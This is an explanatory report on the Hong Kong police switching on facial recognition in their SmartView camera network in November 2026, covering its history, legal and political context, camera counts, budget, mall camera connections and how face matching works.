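# Facial recognition in Hong Kong's police camera network

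## What did Hong Kong switch on in November 2026?

On Monday 16 November 2026, the Hong Kong police switched on facial recognition in SmartView (銳眼 in Chinese), their programme that links cameras in streets and other public places into a single system. Facial recognition software measures how alike two images of faces are, and the police use it to look for one person among the many who pass the cameras. SmartView began in 2024, had about 11,000 cameras at the end of 2025 and should reach about 60,000 in 2028.

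Joe Chow, the Commissioner of Police, announced the starting date on Saturday 14 November, after a parade at the Police College. Noovo Info's *Hong Kong active la reconnaissance faciale par IA sur son réseau* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report of the launch, quotes his assurance that the new function would be a "guarantee for law-abiding citizens". *逾萬支鏡頭升級 銳眼明天起能認人* (2026), from the Hong Kong newspaper Wen Wei Po (香港文匯報), gives a longer version of the remark. In it, Chow adds that the system is a form of monitoring for people tempted to break the law and that he hopes they will think harder about the consequences, so he was promising deterrence as well as faster investigations.

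Chow would not say whether an offender could defeat the system by wearing a mask. According to *警務處處長周一鳴：銳眼計劃下周一啟動人面識別功能* (2026), from the daily Sing Tao (星島日報), he declined to disclose technical details or the system's limits because offenders could exploit them. He insisted that the police could catch a suspect in any disguise, but for now that claim rests on his word. The next day he said the system would mainly be used for criminal investigation and finding missing elderly people, and that officers must not abuse it or use it casually, as 星島日報's *警方銳眼AI人面辨識啟動在即 周一鳴強調成效與私隱保障並重* (2026) reported.

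### Were the cameras already recognising faces?

The police have been installing the cameras in public places since 2024, and they added facial recognition in November 2026. Nieuws.nl's *Hongkong voert AI-gezichtsherkenning in op straat* (2026), a Dutch article based on agency copy, wrongly reports that about 5,000 camera systems had been installed "with the functionalities" since 2024, implying that they were already recognising faces. It also wrongly describes the November launch as their extension to public space. The French version of the agency report says only that more than 5,000 cameras have gone up since 2024.

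In February 2026, with some 11,000 cameras already in use, Chow told a television programme that he hoped to adopt facial recognition that year or the next, according to *Police hope to adopt CCTV facial recognition this year* (2026), a report by the city's public broadcaster, RTHK. Legal and technical questions were still open then, Cheng reported in the South China Morning Post article *Hong Kong aims to add facial recognition to public CCTVs this year*.

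The police had already used the system to search real passers-by a few weeks before its official start in November. In a trial in October 2026, they gave the system a photograph of a missing care-home resident in their eighties, and officers located the resident within 90 minutes of learning of the disappearance. The case appears in the anoni.net community's *香港銳眼計劃的臉部辨識與商場鏡頭接入* (2026), a digest of Hong Kong news coverage.

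In SmartView, the cameras supply pictures and computers elsewhere analyse them, although people speak of "facial recognition cameras" as if the camera did the recognising. An officer explained in RTHK's *Police eye year-end facial recognition use in CCTVs* (2025): "When our backend is ready, then facial recognition can be activated." A camera installed on a lamppost in 2024 can therefore gain the function two years later without being replaced, so installation dates don't show when face searches began.

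The Dutch article also attributes almost 3,000 arrests to the AI functions. That number comes from a police figure of 2,831, which covers the whole camera programme up to 31 October 2026, so facial recognition could have contributed only through the trial.

### What could the cameras do before, and what can they do now?

A basic surveillance camera only records footage, which is stored for a limited time. If the police want to know whether a suspect walked down a certain street, somebody has to watch the recording. If 11,000 cameras run day and night, they produce 264,000 hours of footage every day, far more than any force could view. Senior Superintendent Leung Ming-leung of the police Operations Bureau told reporters in early November that tracking a person through footage by eye takes a great deal of manpower and time, as The Standard's *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View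 CCTV system* (2026) reported.

Software can do part of the monitoring without identifying anyone. Crowd-counting software detects human shapes in the picture and estimates how many people are there or how densely they are standing, which helps officers decide when to close a street or station entrance. Hong Kong Police Force's *SmartView*, the force's public page on the programme, lists managing crowds at public events as one of the cameras' official purposes. The page's pre-launch version does not mention facial recognition.

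Reading number plates goes a step further, since it identifies a particular vehicle, though not who is driving it. The software finds the plate in the picture and converts its characters to text, which a computer can check against a list of wanted vehicles. From the end of July 2025, about 60 patrol cars carried cameras that could do this, according to Biometric Update's *Hong Kong to increase the number of facial recognition cameras*, a trade press article whose headline is easy to misread on dates. Plates are well suited to machine reading because they are made to be read, each should be unique, and the text either matches an entry on the list or does not.

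To search for a person's face, the software measures it in a photograph and turns it into a list of numbers called a facial template. It does the same with faces in the camera pictures and scores how similar each template is to the first. When a score passes a preset threshold, the system reports a possible match, but the two faces may still belong to different people. Two days after the launch, the police told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the AI features are investigative tools and that officers must review the results and test them by other means before acting (Zhao, 2026, *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*).

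Since 16 November, officers have been able to use the function in two ways, which the police had described at a briefing on 5 November. One is retrospective search. Officers enter a suspect's features, and the system searches recorded footage from chosen cameras and hours for that person, which saves officers hours of viewing. The other is the real-time alert. If a family reports a vulnerable elderly relative missing, supplies a recent photograph and gives its authorisation, the system can alert officers when a live camera captures a face that resembles the one in the photograph. The old system could hardly do this, because no team of officers could watch thousands of live pictures for one face.

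At the November briefing, a police superintendent said the force will not run facial recognition on all cameras because computing power is limited, but can direct capacity to particular cameras for round-the-clock analysis when it needs to. News reports of facial recognition "across" the network therefore do not mean that computers compare every face on every camera at every moment. Press reports also seem to conflict about the system's hours. Some outlets reported that the function would not run around the clock and that an officer of inspector rank or above must approve each use, while others, including The Standard, reported that the system works 24 hours a day. The anoni.net community suggests that both may be true, because a search can run continuously once an officer has approved it, without constant comparison on every camera. This is an inference, but it fits the superintendent's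 description. The force could relax the computing limit by buying more computers.

### How does this differ from unlocking a phone?

Many people use facial recognition several times a day to unlock a phone, which is a much easier task than the one the Hong Kong police have set their system. Someone who holds up the phone is in effect claiming to be its owner, and the phone checks that claim against the one face the owner registered beforehand. Engineers call this verification, or one-to-one matching. The owner stands still in front of the lens, and if the phone fails to recognize her, she types in a code.

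Looking for a person in a crowd is a different task, which engineers call identification, because people in the street have not claimed an identity for the software to check. The officer in the 2025 RTHK report said police would enter the identity or facial features of a suspect or a high-risk missing person, then "ask the system if any camera captures that person". To find that person, the software has to examine the faces of people the police are not looking for. It can rule out a passer-by only after measuring their face and finding that it differs enough from the one in the photograph.

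The number of comparisons also affects how much an error rate matters. A phone makes a handful of comparisons a day, nearly all of them with its owner's face. A search across busy streets may make many thousands to find one suspect, and each could produce a false match, a report that two images show the same person when they do not. An error rate too low for a phone's owner to notice can therefore send officers after the wrong people. The burden of a mistake also shifts from the phone's owner, who knows at once that the phone has failed, to a passer-by, who cannot know that the system has confused her with a suspect unless an officer approaches her.

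This is why high accuracy on phones or at airport passport gates is little evidence of how accurate SmartView is. In both cases, the person cooperates and the software checks only one claimed identity.

### Who runs the system, and under what political conditions?

Britain governed Hong Kong until 1997, when the city returned to China as a special administrative region. Under "one country, two systems", it kept its own courts, currency, border controls and police, while Beijing took charge of defence and foreign affairs. Beijing also has final authority to interpret the Basic Law, the city's constitutional document.

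Commissioner Chow leads the single police force that covers the whole city. The force answers to the Security Bureau, the government department for law and order, headed by the Secretary for Security, Chris Tang. In 2025, Tang told legislators that the AI functions would monitor crowds and read number plates, and that they would "naturally" apply to people too, for example to follow a suspect. Other departments also take part in SmartView, and a government task force under the Deputy Chief Secretary for Administration oversees it. The Legislative Council, the city's legislature, examines and funds the programme. Since Beijing rewrote the election rules in 2021, voters directly elect only 20 of the council's 90 members, and a committee vets every candidate.

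The largest protests in Hong Kong's history began in 2019 over a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China. They grew into a movement for democracy and against the conduct of the police, who arrested more than 10,000 people. Protesters were already worried about surveillance. Many covered their faces, and in August 2019 some cut down "smart" lampposts, which they suspected were being used to spy on them. The government denied that the lampposts could recognise faces. The police now mount SmartView cameras on smart lampposts, among other places.

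Beijing responded to the protests by imposing a national security law in June 2020 without a vote in Hong Kong's legislature. Biometric Update's *Hong Kong gets more cameras sparking fears of repression* summarised the law as targeting secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign organisations. The maximum penalty is life imprisonment.

In March 2024 the Legislative Council passed a second law, the Safeguarding National Security Ordinance. It covers treason, insurrection, sabotage, espionage, theft of state secrets and "external interference", meaning certain kinds of cooperation with foreign governments or organisations. SmartView began in the same year.

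These laws affect what the police may use the cameras to look for. At the launch, Chow spoke of looking for offenders and missing elderly people, and neither use depends on the security laws. But the force's page on SmartView lists "Safeguarding National Security" first among the system's purposes, ahead of preventing and detecting crime, and the police repeated that purpose in their statement of 18 November. In Hong Kong, national security covers offences that can consist of political speech or organisation, so SmartView's stated purposes could allow a search for a political activist as well as a robber.

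## How did the police cameras come to have facial recognition?

In February 2024, Hong Kong's police commissioner declined to rule out facial recognition. His successor switched it on 33 months later. By then, many residents had distrusted such cameras for years because of the lampposts that protesters attacked in 2019.

### What did the government promise about the smart lampposts?

In June 2019, the government put up 50 "smart" lampposts in Kowloon, the first of about 400. They belonged to its technology office, not the police, and collected data on weather, air quality and traffic. Their cameras took a snapshot of the road every two minutes, and equipment inside the post lowered the resolution before sending the picture on. According to the Hong Kong Government's *A closer look at technologies applied in smart lampposts*, the official record of a briefing on 16 July, the posts had no facial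 recognition function, and no third party would receive their images for that purpose. The office also left three functions switched off because of privacy worries, including number plate reading, and said it would activate them only "upon public consensus".

The next day, Tony Wong, the official who had led the briefing, told a radio programme that law enforcement agencies would receive no data from the posts. He also promised a "wide-ranging consultation", as Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported. Charles Mok, who represented the information technology sector in the legislature, replied that the government should consult the public, not just a closed committee of experts. On 18 July the government added, in *Smart lamppost rumour clarified* (2019), that the posts would not count people.

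These assurances did not persuade the protesters. On 24 August a masked group pulled down one lamppost and damaged 19 others, according to CNN (2019). That night a government spokesman repeated that the posts could not recognise faces and accused "irrational protesters" of ignoring the facts (Hong Kong Government, *Government response to protests in Kowloon*, 2019). But the protesters were worried about what the posts might do later. Joshua Wong, a prominent democracy activist, asked CNN whether the government could promise "never" to install facial recognition in them, and predicted that it would not. The minister for technology, Nicholas Yang, had confirmed that the posts had some capacity for visual analysis and tracking, though he said nobody had ever activated it. An anonymous representative of one protest group complained to the South China Morning Post that the government had not explained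 the project properly or consulted people before starting it.

Stuart Hargreaves, a law professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told CNN he saw no evidence that the lampposts were a cover for surveillance. He thought people's underlying fear was for their civil liberties in general. He also said the government could change the privacy law whenever it liked, though he saw no sign that it planned to.

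In March 2020 the government's expert committee recommended replacing the cameras with technology that intrudes less on privacy, according to the Hong Kong Government's *Government releases Multi-functional Smart Lampposts Technical Advisory Ad Hoc Committee Report*. The committee also wanted a "rigorous, credible and transparent" procedure for approving any new use of the posts before installation, with the decision made fully public.

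The 2019 assurances described one project as it stood at the time, and officials did not promise that the police would never use such technology. But SmartView now does several things that the government disclaimed or held back that summer. It counts crowds, reads number plates and recognises faces, and some of its cameras are mounted on smart lampposts.

### When did officials decide to add it?

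The government announced the new police cameras in January 2024. Warner Cheuk, the Deputy Chief Secretary for Administration, said it would install 600 by the end of June and another 1,400 in the second half of the year. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported that he did not reveal the cameras' locations or resolution. The resolution would have helped indicate whether they could be used for facial recognition, since software needs a fairly sharp picture to tell faces apart.

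Raymond Siu, then Commissioner of Police, said on television on 11 February that the force was still preparing but "won't rule out the possibility" of facial recognition, because advanced technology would help officers work more effectively. According to RTHK (2024), he told viewers not to worry about privacy and said officers would consult the Privacy Commissioner, whose office supervises the city's data protection law. Lo, in *Facial recognition technology could be used in Hong Kong to fight crime*, reported that in the same appearance Siu also promised guidelines on the use of personal information from the cameras and did not exclude using that information in national security cases.

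Siu was more open about this than the force was in its publicity. A Chinese-language police leaflet on the camera scheme gives three purposes: deterring crime (especially street crime), providing leads after a crime, and managing crowds. It does not list national security, which now comes first on the force's SmartView page.

In July 2024, Chris Tang, the Secretary for Security, told the South China Morning Post that the police cameras would adopt facial recognition. In *Hong Kong police surveillance cameras in public places will have facial recognition*, Ma (2024) quotes him calling this "a natural trend" that many other jurisdictions had already followed. He also argued that it would save time, since AI could identify a robber "instantly" where officers might need hours. The police then had 15 cameras, all in a trial in the crowded district of Mong Kok, so Tang had settled on facial recognition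 while the network was still small. He gave no date, and The Standard reported that the authorities were still examining the procedures they would need.

### Was there a trial on the Shenzhen border?

A pilot of facial recognition took place in late 2024 at a checkpoint gate in Chung Ying Street, on the border with the mainland city of Shenzhen. Biometric Update's *Hong Kong Police are integrating CCTV with Beijing's Sharp Eyes project* mentions the pilot while discussing police cameras, so a reader could easily mistake it for a test of street cameras.

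Chung Ying Street lies in a closed area that people need a permit to enter. On 23 December 2024 the government opened a new checkpoint there with "contactless channels", which let people who live or work in the street walk through without stopping to show a permit or give a fingerprint, according to *Reprovisioned checkpoint opens* (2024), a government news item. The Hong Kong Police Force's *Sha Tau Kok Chung Ying Street (e-Corridor) Check Point* explains that permit holders register first and that the software then compares their faces with a stored database. A police newsletter credits the design to the force's Border District and the Immigration Department.

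People at the gate show no card, so the software presumably has to pick each of them out from everyone on the register, which is harder than unlocking a phone. But they all signed up and walk towards the camera expecting it to recognise them, so the police can't have learned much from the pilot about finding a stranger in a crowd. The pilot does show that the force was helping to build facial recognition systems by 2024. The article's headline claim equates SmartView with Sharp Eyes, a mainland surveillance project, but the article gives no evidence of a connection beyond the name.

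### Why did the police miss their 2025 target?

In 2025, during the legislature's annual examination of the budget, the legislator Chan Hak-kan asked the Hong Kong Police Force whether the new cameras had facial recognition capabilities. The force did not answer yes or no in its written *Replies to initial written questions raised by Legislative Council Members*. It said it was studying how police elsewhere used cameras and hoped to bring in more advanced technologies, such as crowd analysis, facial recognition and number plate reading. The force promised an independent privacy assessment of its plan to bring in footage from other organisations' cameras, and said it would seek advice from the Department of Justice and the Privacy Commissioner, but it made no such promise for facial recognition.

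By late July 2025, the force had installed 3,162 cameras. Senior Superintendent Leung told reporters at the time that many of the new ones already had facial recognition, RTHK reported. The Standard wrote that "some" had the function built in and that it would stay inactive until the police activated the central system. Leung would not say how many cameras had it. The police had therefore bought and mounted cameras with facial recognition before they told the public when they hoped to use it.

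At the same press conference, they set a target of the end of 2025, which they later missed. Reports differ on how firm the target was. RTHK wrote of plans to "adopt" the technology by then, and The Standard of a "pilot". Leung himself was more cautious, saying "We will see if it's possible," according to Security Today's *Hong Kong police could deploy facial recognition technology in CCTV system*, a reprint of a South China Morning Post report. He said the obstacle was that the "backend", meaning the central computers, was not ready.

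On 3 October 2025 Tang told legislators that the system still had no facial recognition. He said the police were studying what resources it would require, which technology to use and what to do first, and "we will report to the public when we have results." With less than three months of the year left, he did not repeat the target. He again said that AI would be applied to people, using a word that The Star's *HK to install surveillance cameras with AI facial recognition* (2025) translated as "naturally" and The Standard as "inevitably".

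The police did not launch facial recognition that year. On 15 February 2026, Siu's successor, Joe Chow, said on television that he hoped to start in 2026 or 2027. Reports differed on the reasons for the delay. RTHK listed technical issues, public acceptance and the legal framework. According to The Standard, Chow said the force already had the technical capacity and was working on the legal framework, training and public acceptance. Perhaps the force had the software but not yet a system that could run it across thousands of cameras, which would fit Leung's remark about the backend. Neither outlet reported which legal question Chow meant.

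Funding may also have contributed to the delay. In February and March 2026 the government asked legislators to fund the next phases of SmartView, including a "video analytics toolbox" that would use AI to search footage for people and vehicles. It expected to award the contract in April. A November launch would fit that timetable, but this is an inference, since none of these statements links the delay to funding.

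The police were still testing facial recognition on 18 October 2026, according to Zhou's *香港要把商场摄像头接进警方系统，下一步是人脸识别* (2026), an article from the mainland news site Guancha. At a press briefing on 5 November, they said they expected to add it that month. METROHK's *警「銳眼計劃」閉路電視本月加入人臉識別功能* (2026) reported that all 60,000 cameras should be able to use it by 2028.

Coverage of the briefing does not explain how the police had resolved the legal question that Chow raised in February. The police cited their legal team and the Privacy Commissioner in support of a different step, connecting cameras in shopping malls. *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (2026), the English version of the anoni.net community's news digest, reports that one officer said the Commissioner had found "absolutely no problem" with connecting them. As of 8 November, the community could find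 no public response from the Commissioner's office, which supervises the police on privacy, so the Commissioner's view was known only from police statements.

### Did anyone consult the public?

Officials told the public about facial recognition, but there is no sign that they consulted the public about it. The government came closest to doing so when it put the next phases of SmartView to the Legislative Council. In *Development of the Territory-wide Closed-Circuit Television System under the "SmartView" programme* (2026), which the security panel discussed on 24 February, the Security Bureau and the police said they planned to add AI functions for the "early identification of persons involved in serious crime or wanted persons". They repeated this in a second paper with the same title (2026), requesting about HK$4.07 billion from the finance committee. Neither paper contains the words "facial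 recognition". Legislators almost certainly knew what was meant, since Chow had discussed it on television nine days before the panel met, but the papers were vaguer than what he had told viewers.

The second paper's "Public consultation" section is two sentences long. It states that the government consulted the security panel and that the panel supported the proposal. This is a narrow form of consultation, because so few of the council's members are directly elected. It also falls well short of the "public consensus" that the technology office wanted in 2019 before it would allow number-plate recognition on lampposts. Neither paper mentions an approval procedure like the one the lamppost committee recommended in 2020.

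The police received at least one proposal that called for wider discussion. In September 2025 the Sai Kung District Council, which advises the government on local matters in the east of the city, considered a plan to catch noisy and dangerous drivers. It included a trial of facial recognition for repeat offenders who covered their number plates or faces, or fled after accidents. The Hong Kong Police Force's *香港警務處 (將軍澳警區)就 SKDC(M)文件第 81/25 號的回應* (2025) records that the trial would be limited to a few high-risk places, chosen only after full discussion by the council and the community. In the Hong Kong Police Force's *香港警務處 (西貢分區)就 SKDC(M)文件第 81/25 號的回應* (2025), the local police division described its cameras and patrol cars and said in one sentence that the force was studying AI further. It thanked the council for its suggestions but did not address the idea of a public discussion.

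Tang and Chow both said that people had accepted the cameras. In 2024 Tang said that residents and businesses "from all walks of life" did not object to them. Chow said in February 2026 that society had broadly opposed such cameras 20 or 30 years earlier but that "times have changed", and pointed to how common they had become elsewhere. They may be right about the cameras, but accepting cameras does not mean accepting facial recognition, and neither man cited a survey on either. Chow had made public acceptance one of the conditions for going ahead, but the reports do not say how he meant to measure it.

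Chow promised in February that the police would make announcements before they used facial recognition, so that officers and the community could adapt. He repeated on the radio that they would brief the public first, as The Standard reported. He narrowly kept his word for the official launch, since the police held the briefing eleven days ahead and gave the exact date two days ahead. The October trial is harder to reconcile with that promise. The police were by then searching for a real missing person among passers-by, and although the press had reported that tests were under way, the force did not describe that search until the briefing on 5 November.

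## How many cameras are there, who owns them and what will 60,000 cost?

SmartView had roughly 11,000 cameras at the end of 2025. The police had installed about 5,000 of them. The other 6,000 or so were connected cameras, which belong to other government departments and organisations and send their pictures to the police system. The Security Bureau and the police gave these figures in their February 2026 funding paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council's security panel. They plan to reach 60,000 cameras in 2028, then add about 6,500 by March 2031 with newly developed districts in mind, for a total of about 66,500.

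Chow described 60,000 cameras as only the initial stage and said officials would consider expanding the network later, according to The Standard's *Facial recognition could come to HKs CCTV network*.

### Why do the published counts differ?

News reports often count installed and connected cameras together. In November 2026 The Standard wrote that the first phase had ended with more than 10,000 cameras "installed", and Wen Wei Po used the same word. In February, RTHK's *Govt seeks funding to expand CCTV system* (2026) had put the first phase at 5,000 cameras, which is the number of police-owned cameras. The difference is mostly the 6,000 connected cameras, though a reader comparing these reports could conclude that the police had doubled their own cameras in nine months.

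The 2028 target of 60,000 cameras is a total that includes the 11,000 SmartView already had, but The Standard's *Security chief defends 4b hyper compressed budget for CCTV expansion* describes the budget as paying to install 60,000.

The police had 3,162 cameras of their own in late July 2025 and more than 4,500 by October, according to the government news item *District governance*. The number of connected cameras, which belong to other bodies, seems to have grown faster. RTHK reported that July that the police would start bringing in other bodies' footage in the coming months and hoped to finish in two to three years. Five months later, they had about 6,000 connected cameras. If they started from close to zero that summer, they connected more cameras in five months than they had installed since the programme began in April 2024.

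Singapore's police have installed about 90,000 cameras, according to the Hong Kong Police Force's SmartView page. Singapore has roughly 6 million people and Hong Kong 7.5 million, so even with 60,000 cameras Hong Kong would have about half as many per resident. The comparison is rough because the Hong Kong total includes cameras that the police did not install.

### Can the network reach 60,000 by 2028?

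SmartView needs about 49,000 more cameras to get from 11,000 to 60,000. The government plans to add "over 20,000" a year, and the second phase lasts two years, from April 2026 to March 2028. At exactly 20,000 a year, the network would have about 51,000 cameras when that phase ends. To reach 60,000 by then, the police would have to add 24,500 a year, or about 67 a day. That is roughly four times the average pace of the first phase, counting both installed and connected cameras.

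The target is easier to meet if "in 2028" means any time that year. At 20,000 cameras a year from April 2026, the network would reach 60,000 in about September 2028, half a year after the second phase officially ends.

Progress is hard to judge. At the planned rate, SmartView should have passed 20,000 cameras by mid-November 2026, but both newspapers were still reporting "more than 10,000" that month. Either they were repeating an old figure or the second phase has started slowly.

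Wen Wei Po also reported a goal of at least 15,000 cameras by the end of 2027, which seems more likely to mean the police's own cameras than the whole network. The police had 5,000 cameras at the end of 2025, and adding 5,000 a year would bring them to 15,000 two years later. That rate matches the low end of what Tang described in June 2025, when he spoke of adding 5,000 to 7,000 a year for two years, according to TVB News' *Chris Tang said CCTV from Public Housing Estates and MTR could be* (2025). If the goal covered the whole network, the police would then have to add 45,000 cameras in a single year to reach 60,000, which is hard to believe.

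### How many of the added cameras will be new?

The funding papers do not break the 49,000 down into new cameras and connected ones. The 20,000 a year covers both, according to a Hong Kong Free Press extract in Information for Practice's *Hong Kong police may add facial recognition to CCTV cameras this year* (2026).

Two published figures allow a guess at how many of the cameras will be connected ones rather than the police's own, but they suggest different answers. If the police have about 15,000 cameras of their own at the end of 2027 and the network reaches 60,000 the following year, up to three quarters of the total could be connected cameras. Tang's remarks on price suggest a smaller share. He told the security panel in February that the cameras make up about 1 per cent of the cost, at roughly HK$1,000 each. One per cent of the budget is about HK$41 million, which would buy some 41,000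 cameras at that price, or most of those planned for both phases. If the police bought only 10,000, they would spend about a quarter of 1 per cent of the budget on them.

Tang was using round numbers to defend a budget, so his remark isn't conclusive. The police connected the first 6,000 cameras at a rate of 67 a day. They could hardly install new ones that fast, which is a reason to expect them to rely heavily on other people's cameras. But Senior Superintendent Leung said in 2025 that other bodies' systems may have different specifications and need upgrades or extra equipment before the police can use them.

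### What does the expansion cost?

The government estimated the one-off cost of the second and third phases at HK$4.07 billion, or about US$520 million. The two phases are supposed to add roughly 55,500 cameras, which works out to about HK$73,000 per camera. Tang gave the price of the device itself as HK$1,000, so most of the money goes on things other than the cameras themselves.

Optical fibre connections are the largest item, at HK$1.31 billion, almost a third of the one-off cost. Contractors would receive HK$956 million for designing, installing and supporting the system. Hardware (cameras, servers, storage and network equipment) costs HK$893 million, and software costs HK$353 million. Another HK$216 million pays for contract IT staff. The rest is mainly a contingency reserve, site works, testing, and security and privacy assessments. The budget also includes HK$1.2 million for training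 officers to operate the system, about 0.03 per cent of the total, though the force may pay for other training elsewhere.

The table shows the estimates, in millions of Hong Kong dollars, from the paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council's finance committee. "Police staff" means the force's own project and management staff, whom it pays from its existing budget. Each financial year begins in April.

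| Financial year | One-off spending | Running costs | Police staff | Notional savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026-27 | 909.9 | 72.9 | 32.4 | 0 |
| 2027-28 | 990.4 | 80.3 | 32.4 | 0 |
| 2028-29 | 497.8 | 84.9 | 32.4 | 19.7 |
| 2029-30 | 258.6 | 100.2 | 32.4 | 19.7 |
| 2030-31 | 286.3 | 101.7 | 32.4 | 19.7 |
| 2031-32 | 1,123.5 | 103.1 | 32.4 | 19.7 |
| 2032-33 to 2035-36, each year | 0 | 129.6 | 25.7 | 19.7 |
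| 2036-37 | 0 | 243.1 | 25.7 | 19.7 |
| Total | 4,066.5 | 1,304.5 | 323.3 | 177.7 |

The three kinds of cost add up to HK$5.69 billion by 2036-37, about 40 per cent more than the HK$4.07 billion in most headlines. The higher figure excludes whatever the government spent on the first phase.

The most expensive year is 2031-32, which begins just after the whole system is due to be fully operational. Almost half of that year's one-off spending, HK$549 million, is for implementation services. The paper gives no reason for this late peak. It could be a final payment to the contractor on completion, or the first round of replacing old equipment.

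Running costs nearly double in 2036-37, mainly because hardware maintenance rises from HK$56 million to HK$145 million a year. The government attributes the gradual increase in running costs to the growing number of cameras, but ageing equipment seems a likelier cause of this jump because the plan adds no cameras after March 2031. The paper lists the higher running costs for 2036-37 "onwards", but the HK$5.69 billion total includes only one year at that level.

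The police expect to save HK$19.7 million a year from 2028-29, mostly because officers will spend less time searching through footage. These savings are "notional" because the force will not cut any posts. The hours saved are scattered among officers who also do other work, and the force will use the time for other duties. Over nine years the savings come to HK$178 million, about 3 per cent of the cost. From 2032-33 the annual savings would be less than the HK$25.7 million a year the police would spend on staff to manage the system.

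So saved labour isn't enough to justify SmartView, although officials often mention it. The estimate leaves out any benefit to the public from using the cameras to help solve or prevent crimes, and the government did not try to put a price on that benefit.

### Who approved the money, and who got the contract?

The finance committee approved the funds on 27 March 2026, as TVB News' *LegCo approves $4.06bn for expanded "SmartView" surveillance network* (2026) reported. Some legislators worried about the cost, including HK$26 million a year for staff, and asked whether the AI software might soon become outdated. Officials replied that the system's value should not be "purely measured in monetary terms" and pointed to its role in preventing crime.

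Tang had already told the panel in February that the budget was "hyper-compressed" and final, with no padding for legislators to cut.

The government expected to award the contract in April 2026, but neither funding paper names a supplier, and the winner's identity does not seem to be public. The police had proposed "direct engagement", or negotiating with a chosen supplier without an open tender. They cited a "geopolitical risk assessment" and possible long-term risks to the supply chain and information security, and wanted the new equipment to work smoothly with that of the first phase. Tang told the panel that the government had to make sure geopolitics did not affect the supply of equipment.

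The worry about supply is reasonable, because a network of this size needs spare parts and software updates for many years, and a foreign government could stop a supplier from providing them. But the papers do not identify the countries or companies that concern the police, and the wish for a smooth fit with the first phase favours whoever built it. Direct engagement also removes competing bids, the usual test of a price. Legislators therefore had little besides the government's own estimates to check Tang's assurance that HK$4.07 billion was the lowest possible figure.

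### Whose cameras are the police connecting?

Before SmartView, an investigator who wanted to follow a suspect across the city had to ask each department or company for its footage and piece the recordings together. Officers can now search footage from connected cameras directly from the police system, which saves a lot of time in an urgent case. The cameras' owners no longer have to handle each request and may not know what the police looked at.

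The police already receive images from government departments and from the MTR Corporation, which runs the city's railway. For the second and third phases, the funding papers list tunnels, sports venues, the airport, border crossings and the common areas of public housing estates. According to METROHK, Tang said on 18 October 2026 that the airport, the railway and the estates were now connected, but he did not say how many of their cameras were. The estates may matter most for everyday privacy, because public rental flats house about two million people and a camera in a common area can record when residents come and go and who visits them.

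The police are also installing more cameras of their own. The first phase concentrated on places with a lot of crime and pedestrians. The next phases will also cover major roads, critical infrastructure, entrances to MTR stations, Light Rail platforms and transport interchanges.

According to *District governance*, the police have in turn shared video with the Drainage Services Department to help it monitor flooding, so SmartView has uses outside policing.

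### Which shopping malls will join?

In July 2025 the police said they would next study whether to connect cameras in private malls, industrial buildings and commercial towers. By February 2026 they were negotiating with mall operators. Chow wanted malls that were crowded or in "rather strategic" locations. RTHK reported him as saying that the people passing by a mall can make its location strategic, regardless of what happens inside. Many Hong Kong malls are the normal route between a station and the surrounding housing, so a mall camera can fill a gap between two street cameras. Chow added that the police might connect other malls later if needed.

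The Standard paraphrased Chow as saying that taking part is "not mandatory for all malls". This could mean that any mall may refuse, or only that the police do not need every mall.

In October Tang said the talks were in their final stage. He said the police might need a live connection in places with a lot of crime and would decide case by case whether it should run around the clock, according to Zhou. 森焱 (2026) reported in *警方「銳眼」月內加人臉識別 至少 4 商場同意接入閉路電視* that at least four malls had agreed by early November. The police expected to connect the first of them by the end of the year at the earliest.

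The news site HK01, citing unnamed sources, named the first four malls, and another Hong Kong outlet, The Collective HK, reported who owns them. Sino Group, a property developer, owns Tuen Mun Town Plaza and Olympian City. Two public housing bodies own the others. Kwai Chung Shopping Centre belongs to the Housing Authority, and Sierra Life, in Fanling, belongs to the Housing Society. Both reports appear in *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme*. Only two of the four malls are commercial in the ordinary sense, so the malls' agreement to join is weak evidence of how willing private landlords are.

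The police said malls had responded very positively, but the owners have said almost nothing. On 20 October The Collective HK asked the groups behind 16 malls whether they would take part and whether they would put up extra notices. Two said they had no further information, and several others, including Sino Group, did not reply.

A superintendent said the police can use facial recognition on connected cameras as well as their own, so a search could include shoppers' faces. The police promise on their SmartView page that cameras "installed under this Scheme" will film only public places. A mall's cameras were there before the scheme, and early coverage of the plan did not make clear whether the promise applies to them.

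### Do malls have to tell visitors?

In February 2026 Tang said notices would inform the public in any area where cameras are installed. According to the police page, the government will put up conspicuous notices near the police's own cameras, but the property owner decides whether to display one near a connected camera. About 6,000 of SmartView's 11,000 cameras were connected ones at the end of 2025, so the government's commitment covered fewer than half of the network. That share will shrink if the police expand the network mainly by connecting more cameras.

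Tang was asked in October whether people should know that a mall camera is linked to the police. He said the matter was still under discussion and that telling them might not be necessary. *香港銳眼計劃的臉部辨識與商場鏡頭接入*, citing Sing Tao, reports that the police explained in November that malls already have signs saying they use closed-circuit television. After consulting the Department of Justice and the Privacy Commissioner's office, the police concluded that they did not have to require a SmartView notice under every camera, but said they would encourage malls to put one up.

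The existing signs tell visitors that a camera may be recording them, but not that police officers can open the footage from their desks or search it for a face. Most people would assume that the mall's own guards watch the footage and that the police see it only if they ask for it after a crime. In guidance on cameras issued in October 2025, the Privacy Commissioner acknowledged that the public does not normally expect facial identification or tracking.

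Zhou also argues that a security camera becomes something different once it joins the police network, and that whether citizens know about the link will be an important question in SmartView's next stage.

The police addressed whether the law requires a notice under each camera, but did not explain why malls shouldn't have to put one at each entrance, which would cost very little compared with the rest of the programme. The police already display such notices for their own cameras, so they can't easily argue that a notice would spoil an investigation. For now, visitors to a connected mall will learn of the link only if the landlord mentions it.

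## How does the system find a face, and how often can it be wrong?

The Hong Kong police have not explained how their software picks one face out of video. But nearly all modern systems work in much the same way, so the main steps are well known.

### What happens between the camera and the alert?

A camera sends video, a rapid series of still pictures called frames. The software first scans a frame for faces and marks where each one is. If it misses a face, for example because the person is looking down or an umbrella is in the way, the later steps never happen and the system cannot find that person.

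The software then cuts out each face, rotates it so the eyes are level, and may discard pictures that are too small or blurred. A person walking past a camera appears in dozens of frames, so many systems keep only the best one or two. In the calculations below, a "face capture" means one face passing one camera once.

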